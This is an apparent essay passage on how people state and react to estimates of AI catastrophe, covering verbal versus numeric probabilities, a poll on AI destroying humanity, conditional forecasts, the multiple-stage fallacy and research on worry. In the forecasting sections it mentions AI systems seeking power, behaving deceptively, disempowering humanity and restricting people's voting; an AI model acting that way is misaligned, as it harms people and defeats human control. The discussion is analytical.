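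Some participants received a risk tailored to them, while others received a generic one. With the word alone, the personal version raised the average estimate from 71% to 79%. With the number, it made almost no difference (54.0% against 53.5%). So people seem more able to treat their own case as worse when the risk is described with a vague phrase.

These studies measured how much harm people expected, and the 2020 study did not measure worry. The effect on expected harm may also be specific to the labels used. In everyday use, "common" suggests a chance higher than 1 in 10, so giving the number corrects that impression.

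An alarming number can have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Risk Presentation Format and Fear Message on Laypeople's Risk Perceptions*, Hove and Paek (2015) gave 914 South Korean adults news stories about a carcinogen in sesame oil, H1N1 flu or mad cow disease. Half the stories used numbers, such as a confirmed rate of H1N1 patients of "up to 77%", and half used words, such as "very high". According to the paper's abstract, words produced higher risk perceptions, but its results table and discussion show the reverse. For H1N1, people who saw numbers reported a larger rise in their sense of risk (4.08 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale, p = .004). The difference for the carcinogen was in the same direction but borderline (4.80 against 4.54, p = .055), and there was no significant difference for mad cow disease.

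This comparison is limited evidence about probability phrases because "very high" and "large amount" describe quantities, and because the measure of perceived risk mixed worry with judgements of likelihood and seriousness. Still, readers generally found the stories that used words instead of numbers more uncertain without generally feeling more at risk, which suggests that vagueness alone doesn't frighten people.

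Half of the stories also quoted frightened members of the public. These quotes tended to raise perceived risk for all three topics, although not every difference was significant. For mad cow disease, ratings were highest among readers whose story described the risk in words and included the quotes, but that result was also borderline (p = .052). Articles about p(doom) regularly include both a figure and a frightened insider, and the insider's fear may well affect perceived risk as much as the way the figure is written.

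One explanation that fits both the leaflets and the news stories is that people who read a word guess at a number, and the actual number then calms them if it is lower than their guess or alarms them if it is higher. A reader who takes "a small chance of extinction" to mean one in a thousand would be shocked to learn that the speaker meant 10%, while one who takes "a serious risk" to mean 50% would be relieved by the same number. Ines knows what number her phrase stands for, so it wouldn't surprise her. She could still react to the phrase's direction and the advice it implies, but on the current evidence it's hard to say whether "a real chance" would worry her more or less than "20%".

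### Why speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

On average, people prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called this a paradox in 1990, because the same people both give and receive probabilities. Public institutions also tend to give probabilities in words. According to Mandel and Irwin, one study of tweets from the US National Weather Service found that 99.9% of the probabilities in its forecasts were in words.

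Speakers use words instead of numbers partly because it takes less effort to call something "likely" than to choose between 65% and 75%. Many experts believe that the public can't handle numbers, and some worry that a number would make a guess look scientific. Words are also harder to prove wrong. If events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance keep happening, people will notice, but "there was always some risk" fits almost any outcome.

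Vague wording is a problem for listeners, who may have to make a decision based on the forecast, but they often don't notice it. Budescu and a colleague, Thomas Wallsten, called this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a phrase as they do. Listeners also care less about getting a number when nobody knows the probability precisely, which makes words more defensible for p(doom) than for the weather.

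The public statements about AI fit this pattern. Readers learn very little about the probability from Samuel Marks's "could cause human extinction", and hardly more from Sam Altman's and Demis Hassabis's "above zero". An executive has an obvious motive to avoid a number that will appear in headlines, but a careful scientist who dislikes false precision would use similar words, so readers can't infer the motive from the wording alone.

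When Ines writes a phrase in her own notebook, she is both the speaker and the listener. At first she can't misunderstand it. Six months later, she may no longer remember whether "a real chance" stood for 10% or 30%, and she might read it according to her mood, as something close to 50% on a bad night and as a remote possibility the next morning. She also couldn't tell whether her view had changed. A number written beside the phrase would fix its meaning, but then she would have a number to go back to again. (Reducing forecasts to a few verbal categories also loses some accuracy.)

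### The poll on whether AI will destroy humanity

In October 2025, news sites reported that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure comes from question 54 of a poll of 1,770 US adults by Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The question asked how likely it was that various predictions about AI would "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", the answers were:

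| Answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 34% |
| Not very likely | 32% |
| Not likely at all | 14% |

Because of rounding, the poll gives the total for "very likely" and "somewhat likely" as 53%. Android Central (2025) turned this into a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But only a fifth had called it very likely, and the largest group had chosen "somewhat likely", which is much weaker than thinking that it will happen.

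The 53% is the share of people in the "likely" group, though a reader might also mistake it for the American public's p(doom). The same poll result could come from very different probabilities. If everyone in the "likely" group puts the risk at 15% and everyone else puts it at 1%, the average is 0.53 × 15% + 0.47 × 1%, or about 8%. If the first group means 90% and the second means 30%, the average is about 62%.

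The lower figures have a plausible explanation. A person who gives the end of humanity a 15% chance may well feel that "not very likely" understates it, and so choose the next option up, "somewhat likely". Even professionals, such as the avalanche forecasters, sometimes use "likely" for probabilities well below 50% when the outcome is dangerous.

Other answers in the poll also suggest that many people used "likely" loosely. In the same question, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares total 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both predictions likely. The two aren't strictly contradictory, but it would be hard to consider each of them more probable than not. These people may have meant only that each was a real possibility.

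Other features of the question could also raise the total. The question didn't define "destroy" and set no time limit, so a person could be thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. It also offered no "not sure" option, although 13% of people chose that option when the same poll asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. Some people with no opinion may have picked one of the two middle answers, much as others write "50%" when they don't know.

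The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. This survey and the one with verbal answers had different participants, dates and definitions. Still, a person could say in one that AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity and give a single-digit percentage in the other without feeling any inconsistency.

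The poll can still be useful, because verbal scales may measure something that percentages miss. Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells compared verbal and percentage scales in three experiments in 1996. Answers such as "somewhat likely" shifted more with changes that affected people's intuitive sense of uncertainty, and they predicted preferences and intentions better than percentages did. Windschitl and Wells suggested that asking for a number prompts people to reason by rules, while a verbal scale lets them answer from intuition. Similarly, in Weinstein's flu study, feeling at risk predicted vaccination better than estimates of probability did. So the 53% may be a fair measure of how many Americans have a gut sense that AI could end very badly, and their verbal answers might predict their votes better than percentages would.

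A gut sense of danger is different from worry. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 45% said they were not very concerned or not concerned at all. The question covered every technology, so at least as many people should have expressed concern as would about AI alone. The share may be lower partly because about 14% gave neither answer. But some Americans may also think AI is likely to destroy humanity at some point and not be particularly concerned.

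## Conditional estimates

The YouGov question about AI destroying humanity also didn't specify what companies and governments would do in the meantime. Two people who agree about how dangerous unregulated AI would be could still give opposite answers because one expects strict regulation and the other doesn't. Conditional credences, such as the probability that AI destroys humanity if it stays unregulated, separate beliefs about the danger from beliefs about whether regulation will happen.

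### Adding up the branches

Ines reached her 20% by combining a 60% chance of unrestrained development, a 30% risk of catastrophe if that happens and a 5% risk if it doesn't. Suppose she then reads some discouraging research on alignment and raises the 30% to 40%. Her overall credence becomes:

0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26

This calculation uses the law of total probability. If C is a catastrophe and U is unrestrained development, then:

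P(C) = P(U) × P(C | U) + P(not U) × P(C | not U)

The vertical bar means "given". The branches have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so "not U" includes everything from a short delay to a worldwide ban. Ines's 5% is therefore an average over all these cases.

Ines's overall estimate is still 26%, and the breakdown shows how she reached it. A friend who hears only that she has moved from 20% to 26% can't tell why. She would also have reached 26% if she had kept her old conditional figures and raised the chance of unrestrained development from 60% to 84%, perhaps after an AI treaty collapsed. Bad news about alignment and bad news about politics can raise the overall estimate by the same amount, but they call for different responses.

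Quoting only one branch of a conditional estimate is misleading. "Ines puts the risk at 40%" makes her sound much more alarmed than she is, and "Ines puts the risk at 5%" much less. A campaigner for regulation would be tempted to quote the first figure, and a company that considers itself careful, the second. Adding a condition that the speaker never stated, as one news article did to Evan Hubinger's figure, can make the speaker's overall estimate seem lower than it is.

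A law guaranteeing restraint would cut Ines's estimate of the risk from 26% to 5% only if restraint itself accounts for the whole difference. Governments that manage to restrain AI may also be better at handling accidents. If Ines's 5% partly reflects that, a law forced on less capable governments would help less. Or she may expect governments to act only after a frightening accident. Her 5% would then already include some cases where AI has proved unusually dangerous, and acting earlier might bring the risk below 5%.

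### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Each of the seven possible answers paired a percentage range with a verbal description, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)".

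About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. Most people stayed where they were, but 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The changes depended on how familiar people said they had been with the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
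| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts changed their answers, so the last row is weak evidence that experts became less worried about the risk or more sceptical of the talk.

Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of bins, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

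These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their answers don't represent the public's. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous.

The survey also asked only about the risk if AI development is unimpeded. Someone who answered 70% might think there is a 50% chance that governments intervene, and that the risk would then be 10%. Their overall estimate would be 40%. The condition is easy to miss even in the paper's abstract, which mentions unimpeded development in one sentence and gives 70% in the next as the probability of existential risk from advanced AI. AI researchers' median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey came from the same question without the condition. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that adding the condition may explain some of the gap between the surveys.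 They could have measured its effect by leaving it out for a random half of the audience.

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and newcomers' confidence rose most. The survey had no question about worry. Newcomers who left with higher estimates and more confidence in them may have become more worried, or they may have been relieved to understand the problem better.

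### Conditional trees

Ines chose her condition without much thought. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic method that the Forecasting Research Institute has tried. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate, and for each one gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. In the finished tree, every event splits into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch.

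A team of writers turned the events into 75 questions precise enough that people could later agree on the answers. For example, an interviewee might worry about AI systems taking away people's rights, and the final question lists specific thresholds, such as AI preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The institute used the results to help choose a shortlist, which the same superforecasters and 11 experts then forecast more slowly.

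The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows the average factor by which the estimates rose when forecasters assumed that an event had happened.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | × 13.4 | × 1.9 |
| By 2030, a top lab's AI behaves deceptively in a costly incident | × 3.2 | × 1.1 |
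| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which no human intended, and the world's response is ineffective | × 23.2 | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | × 2.4 | × 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay it too little attention | × 1.3 | × 4.2 |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | × 0.8 | × 1.5 |

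The 13.4 in the first row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven would hardly change theirs on average. One strong opinion also pushed up the 23.2. With so few people, no event was statistically significantly more informative than another, so the table doesn't reliably rank the warning signs.

That one superforecaster is still a good example of how a conditional estimate lets people know years in advance what should reassure them. They gave the 2030 event a 0.5% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it happens, so the route through the event contributes 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of their 0.1% total. If 2030 passes without the event, their estimate should fall by about half.

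The last row shows that a condition can change an estimate without being a cause. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction slightly lower if no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070, perhaps because they took this to mean that nobody had built highly capable AI at all. The experts presumably pictured capable AI that wasn't aligned.

A question about an event that would greatly change a forecast isn't very useful if the event almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also scored each question by how much its answer should change the forecast on average, which depends on both the size of the change and the chance of the event. By this measure, their questions about events up to 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

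In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of four events. They estimated the probability of each combination and the extinction risk if it occurred, and a spreadsheet combined these figures into a total risk that they could check. On average, they put the risk at 0.94% overall, and at 6.21% if AI had killed over a million people without an effective response and experts also thought that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at low cost. They gave that pair of events a 2.82% chance, so it accounted for almost a fifth of the total risk.

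The 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% from the earlier survey, mainly because one person's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. Several months of AI news between the surveys may have raised the estimates, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest that thinking through the scenarios may also have done so.

### Parts that add up to too much

Spelling out how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more probable than "death from an accident". Listing the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

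Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same thing when they asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The other half were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and assigned a total of 69% to those three and "none of the above". Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

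In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying during it at 21%. The two estimates add up to 99%.

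Redelmeier and colleagues thought that a list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to those they knew about. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random error could produce the same pattern. Suppose that errors in memory pull every estimate towards 50%, so that a true probability p becomes 0.9p + 5% on average. A 20% risk then seems like 23%. If someone splits it into four risks of 5%, each seems like 9.5%, and the total comes to 38%. When two outcomes cover every possibility, the errors cancel out and the total stays at 100%.

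Someone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe separately for engineered diseases, war, sabotage and economic takeover, then adds the figures, could therefore get a p(doom) that is too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes a similar point about arguments that list many routes to the same outcome. If each of ten mutually exclusive routes seems to have a 5% chance, the total is 50%.

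Listing causes doesn't always raise the estimate, though. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged death from disease less likely when the question named pneumonia, an improbable cause, and then added the other diseases. A story about AI killing everyone with microscopic robots "or in some other way" might make catastrophe seem less likely for the same reason.

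These experiments also don't show that people estimate more accurately from the shorter description. The Stanford doctors who hadn't seen appendicitis on the list may have failed to think of it, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out what broad categories include. Someone who has never considered how AI could cause a catastrophe may likewise be right to raise their estimate after hearing some of the ways. But they should consider the ways AI could go well in the same detail.

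### Steps that multiply to too little

Splitting a forecast into steps that must all happen tends to push the total down. The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He estimated six steps to a catastrophe by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

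| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
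| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No step looks unlikely by itself, but the total is about 5%. Carlsmith got about 1% with his most optimistic figures and about 40% with his most pessimistic. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and by May 2022 it was above 10%. The table lets readers replace any figure they disagree with. AI has advanced enough since 2021 that many people would now put the first step close to 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if they keep the other figures.

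Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the danger in this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his main example, a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance of the nomination at 75%.

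Winning four stages was strong evidence that Trump was a better candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have been much higher than 50%. People find it hard to revise a belief that far based on victories they are only imagining. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. The final stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had won enough delegates.

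Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is in between. Soares himself got 77% with a three-step version and 69% with the six-step version, where he expected the fallacy to affect him too. One person's quick figures prove little, but they illustrate how the number of steps can change an answer even when the person is watching for the problem.

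Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do depend on many things happening. He gave the example of someone being struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after winning the lottery. Treating that as a single event would hide how unlikely it is. He also thought that the arrival of powerful AI, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope were distinct enough to estimate separately.

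Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) also defends conditional estimates. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that each of his figures already assumed success at the earlier steps. He added that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each stage of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can count its customers at every stage, which has no equivalent for AI catastrophe. Kaufman also admitted that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to 75%, so the long list had inflated one of the steps in his multiplication.

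Soares suggested checking an estimate of catastrophe by breaking down survival in the same way. For illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, the same complaint people make about long arguments for catastrophe. Still, someone who estimates catastrophe at 5% and survival at 22.5% has left 72.5% unexplained, and will probably find a mistake in both estimates.

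Ines's estimate has only two branches, so it leaves less room for either distortion. Her 60% is still a judgement about politics that she might get badly wrong.

### Whether conditions bring relief

A bare "26%" can sound like a fact about the future that Ines can only wait for. "40% if development is unrestrained and 5% if it isn't" shows that much depends on decisions people could still make differently. If restraint causes the difference, every ten-point rise in the probability of restraint lowers her overall estimate by 3.5 points. Seeing this might make her feel less helpless, which might reduce her worry.

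*The future that may (or may not) come* (Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies of climate change messages, with 88 and 120 people. The researchers varied how uncertain a prediction was and whether the message emphasised possible losses or the possibility that the losses wouldn't happen. Greater uncertainty weakened people's intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways when the message emphasised losses, but strengthened them when it emphasised that the losses might not happen. In the second study, feelings of efficacy (the sense that one's actions can make a difference) accounted for these effects.

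So uncertainty can make people feel more or less able to act, depending on how it is described. This is a reason for Ines to write down both branches, since "40% if development is unrestrained" emphasises the loss and the 5% shows that people could avoid it. But Morton and colleagues' main findings concern intentions and efficacy, and someone can feel able to act and still be very worried. Ines might worry more, because she can now keep asking herself whether she has done enough. The messages in the study also weren't conditional, and "this may not happen" is a different claim from "this probably won't happen if governments act".

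Hope alone didn't seem to help the readers of the COVID-19 messages or the patients waiting for a colostomy reversal. But neither group could do much to bring about the better outcome, so these results don't rule out that hope helps people who can act on it.

The choice of condition probably matters too. Voters, employees and governments can influence whether companies build superintelligence without oversight, but nobody can change whether alignment is very hard, even though research can uncover it. Most of the events in the conditional trees are warning signs, and a worried person who adopts them may start searching the news for each one. A conditional estimate also gives Ines three numbers to revise instead of one.

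Even when people can influence a condition, one person usually can't influence it much. If Ines's campaigning raises the chance of restraint by one in a million, it lowers the risk by about one in three million. She may still take comfort from being part of a larger effort, but the conditional estimate doesn't give her personal control over the outcome. An official who drafts AI laws could reasonably feel differently about the same numbers.

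For her friend Marek, the conditional form could make things worse. Suppose he thinks unrestrained development is 95% likely, with a 63% risk of catastrophe, and that restraint would reduce the risk to 5%:

0.95 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

Restraint would lower Marek's estimate even more than Ines's, but he hardly expects it. Writing his 60% this way reminds him that people could prevent the catastrophe and probably won't, which may upset him more than a danger nobody could prevent. He could become angry with the people he holds responsible, or decide it's pointless to try to change their minds.

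A pessimist can look for a condition under which catastrophe is less likely. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected. But comfort from that possibility is as easy to lose as comfort from the lower end of a range, since any sign of fast AI progress would reduce it.

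## Worry, rumination and not knowing

Relief that disappears with the next piece of AI news wouldn't help much with rumination. Clinical psychologists have questionnaires that measure how often unwelcome thoughts return and how hard they are to stop. They also use "worry" and "rumination" more narrowly than most people do.

### Two kinds of repetitive thought

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Worry and Rumination* (Stade and Ruscio, 2022) defines worry as negative, hard-to-control thinking about future events with uncertain outcomes, and rumination as repetitive negative thinking about one's feelings or about past events, especially failures. By these definitions, most of what people call ruminating about AI is worry. Ines is worrying if she lies awake imagining what superintelligence might do to her family. She is ruminating if she keeps asking herself why she can't enjoy anything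 any more, or why she didn't go into alignment research ten years ago.

Worry and rumination are both repetitive, hard to control and made up more of words than of pictures. The only difference that researchers have replicated is that worry is more about the future and rumination more about the past. Even that difference may be partly an artefact, because researchers usually mention the future or the past when they explain the terms to participants.

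Stade and Ruscio combined 719 correlations from studies of 69,305 people. Worry correlated at .51 to .53 with most forms of rumination (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one), or about .6 after they corrected for imprecise questionnaires. They had set roughly .7 as the sign that two measures are redundant, so they concluded that worry and rumination are closely related but not the same.

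The standard questionnaires are:

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State Worry Questionnaire | Worry | 16 | "Many situations make me worry" |
| Response Style Questionnaire (rumination scale) | Rumination when sad or depressed | 22 | "Think about how passive and unmotivated you feel" |
| Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire | Repetitive negative thinking about anything | 15 | "I can't stop dwelling on them" |

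Ehring, Zetsche and colleagues (2011) introduced the Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ) because older questionnaires cover the particular thoughts typical of anxiety or depression. The PTQ instead covers whether thoughts keep coming back, intrude and are hard to drop, seem unproductive, and make it hard to focus on other things. Scores run from 0 to 60. People without a disorder averaged 28, and patients with depression averaged 38.

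The cancer experiments measured worry only just after people read an estimate. A reader who gave a high rating might forget the estimate within hours, while one who gave a low rating might wake up thinking about it every night for a month. The advice about p(doom) is meant to help the second reader, but the ratings would make the first look more worried.

General questionnaires can also miss a change in what someone worries about. If Ines thinks less about AI but starts to dwell on trouble at work, her PTQ score might not change. *Academic stress and employment anxiety among graduating students* avoided this problem by keeping the 15 items and changing only the instructions, so that students answered about their thoughts on graduation and jobs over the previous two weeks. Researchers can also record thoughts closer to when they happen. For *Rumination and Worry in Daily Life*, participants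 carried an electronic device for a week and reported their current worry and rumination eight times a day.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Open questions are hardest on people with high intolerance of uncertainty. Nicholas Carleton defines this as being unable to endure the unpleasant reaction a person has when key information seems to be missing (quoted in Osmanagaoglu, Creswell and Dodd, 2018, *Intolerance of uncertainty, anxiety and worry in children and adolescents*).

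People who score high on intolerance of uncertainty tend to worry a lot. Osmanagaoglu and colleagues found an average correlation of .63 with worry across 22 studies of young people, and of .60 with anxiety across 24. In adults, *A meta-analysis of the relation of intolerance of uncertainty to symptoms* (Gentes and Ruscio, 2011) found a correlation of .57 with symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder, whose main feature is excessive worry. The correlations with symptoms of depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder were .53 and .50. McEvoy, Hyett and colleagues (2019) found an overall correlation of .51 in 181 studies covering seven disorders and 52,402 participants.

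These are large correlations for psychology, but they don't show that intolerance of uncertainty causes worry. Almost all the studies of young people measured them only once. Most also relied entirely on questionnaires, and people who describe themselves gloomily on one questionnaire probably do so on another. The one study that followed young people over time suggested that worry and intolerance of uncertainty influence each other.

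Huang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Intolerance of uncertainty fuels depressive symptoms through rumination*, surveyed 321 adults over two months. They found that rumination statistically accounted for the link between intolerance of uncertainty and depressive symptoms. *Suppression May Improve Adaptation to Worry When Facing Uncertainty* examined a real, shared threat, the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that worry accounted for part of the link between intolerance of uncertainty and fear of the virus.

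Treatment studies give better evidence on whether intolerance of uncertainty causes worry. Therapies that teach people to tolerate uncertainty have reduced symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder, and in one group of patients, changes in intolerance of uncertainty predicted changes in anxiety and depression. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Anxiety Treatments on Repetitive Negative Thinking* describes the evidence for this and other therapies aimed at worry as promising, but notes that they may not reduce worry more than other treatments do.

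If Ines has this difficulty, she will probably find a range harder to tolerate than a single figure. But even a single figure such as "20%" leaves open whether the catastrophe will happen, which is surely the larger uncertainty. A range adds only uncertainty about the probability.

### A shock about as likely as not

An experiment with electric shocks separated these two uncertainties. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 volunteers played 320 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, they saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they received a painful shock to the hand, even if they had guessed correctly. The chance of a snake changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so the volunteers had to keep learning it. They rated their stress every few rounds, and the researchers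 recorded pupil size and skin conductance, which rise with arousal.

People were most stressed when they thought a shock was about as likely as not, and less stressed when they were nearly sure it was coming. Stress followed what the researchers call irreducible uncertainty, which is the chance in the event itself. For an event with probability p, it equals:

p × (1 − p)

At 50% this comes to 0.25, the highest possible value, and at both 10% and 90% it is 0.09. Pupil size and skin conductance followed the same pattern.

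De Berker and colleagues also estimated how unsure each person was about the probability, and how unsure they were about how quickly it was changing. Neither predicted the stress ratings as well as irreducible uncertainty did. (The statistical evidence for this ranking was good but not overwhelming. The researchers put the probability that irreducible uncertainty was the best predictor for more people than any rival at 85%.)

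A range expresses doubt about the probability, so this experiment gives no reason to think that ranges cause stress and, if anything, suggests that they make little difference. If Ines's best guess is 20%, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 whether she writes "20%" or "5% to 40%". Marek's 60% gives 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. Taken literally, the formula implies that Marek would be less stressed if he put the risk at 90%, which gives 0.09.

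There are good reasons not to apply the shock experiment too literally to extinction risk. The volunteers found out within seconds whether they would get a shock, and they had many chances to learn. People whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better (r = .37), so this kind of stress may help people learn about a danger that keeps recurring, but nobody can learn about extinction through repeated experience. Volunteers also took longest to decide when the odds were near 50%, so some of their stress might have come from the difficulty of guessing.

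In the countdown experiments that Sunstein describes, the stated chance of a shock made no difference to people's arousal. De Berker's volunteers learned the chance by receiving shocks, which may be why it affected them. A p(doom) is much more like a chance people are told than one they learn from experience.

### The feeling of not knowing

The feeling of not knowing might also affect people, whatever information they have. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions*, tested this by having students read phrases aloud while they watched a five-minute film clip. Some read phrases such as "I'm not sure what's happening", and others phrases such as "I see what's happening". For each clip, both groups saw the same footage, so the phrases changed only how uncertain they felt.

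Compared with students who read the confident phrases, those who read the uncertain phrases enjoyed pleasant clips more and found an unpleasant clip, about homeless people in New York, more unpleasant. The result for the unpleasant clip was weaker, borderline in one study (p = .05) and not significant in another (p = .15), though it was significant when the researchers combined the two. No group watched the clips without reading such phrases, so the confident phrases may have dulled people's reactions rather than the uncertain phrases strengthening them.

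In another study, which used only pleasant clips, the uncertain phrases made people more curious, and that curiosity explained their stronger feelings. The same might be true of some readers of p(doom) news, who find the subject horrible but can't stop reading about it.

If the effect extends to frightening thoughts, Ines could make imagining a catastrophe worse by telling herself "I don't know". But a range isn't quite the same as "I don't know". Someone who writes "5% to 40%" may feel they have finally described their knowledge correctly, and be less confused than when they defended "20%".

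Uncertainty doesn't always feel bad. Anderson, Carleton and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, suggest that it often does because people tend to imagine bad outcomes when they don't know what will happen. Kruglanski, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting the Worst*, argue that uncertainty often isn't frightening, and that people's past experiences shape what they expect. On either account, how people feel about uncertainty depends more on what they imagine will happen than on how precisely they know the odds.

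### Bad news and no news

The shocks and film clips were over in minutes, but people at risk of Huntington's disease can live with uncertainty for decades. Huntington's is a fatal brain disease that usually begins in adulthood, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Wexler (1992) explains in *The Tiresias complex* that testing became available in 1986, before researchers had found the gene. The early tests relied on nearby genetic markers, so they could greatly raise or lower someone's estimated risk but couldn't give a definite answer.

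Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year. Participants filled in questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before the test, and again about a week, six months and twelve months after receiving their results.

| Result | People | Compared with before the test |
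|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 58 | Less distress at every follow-up |
| Higher risk | 37 | No significant change at any follow-up, but small declines in distress and depression over the year |
| No change in risk | 40 | Lower well-being at every follow-up |

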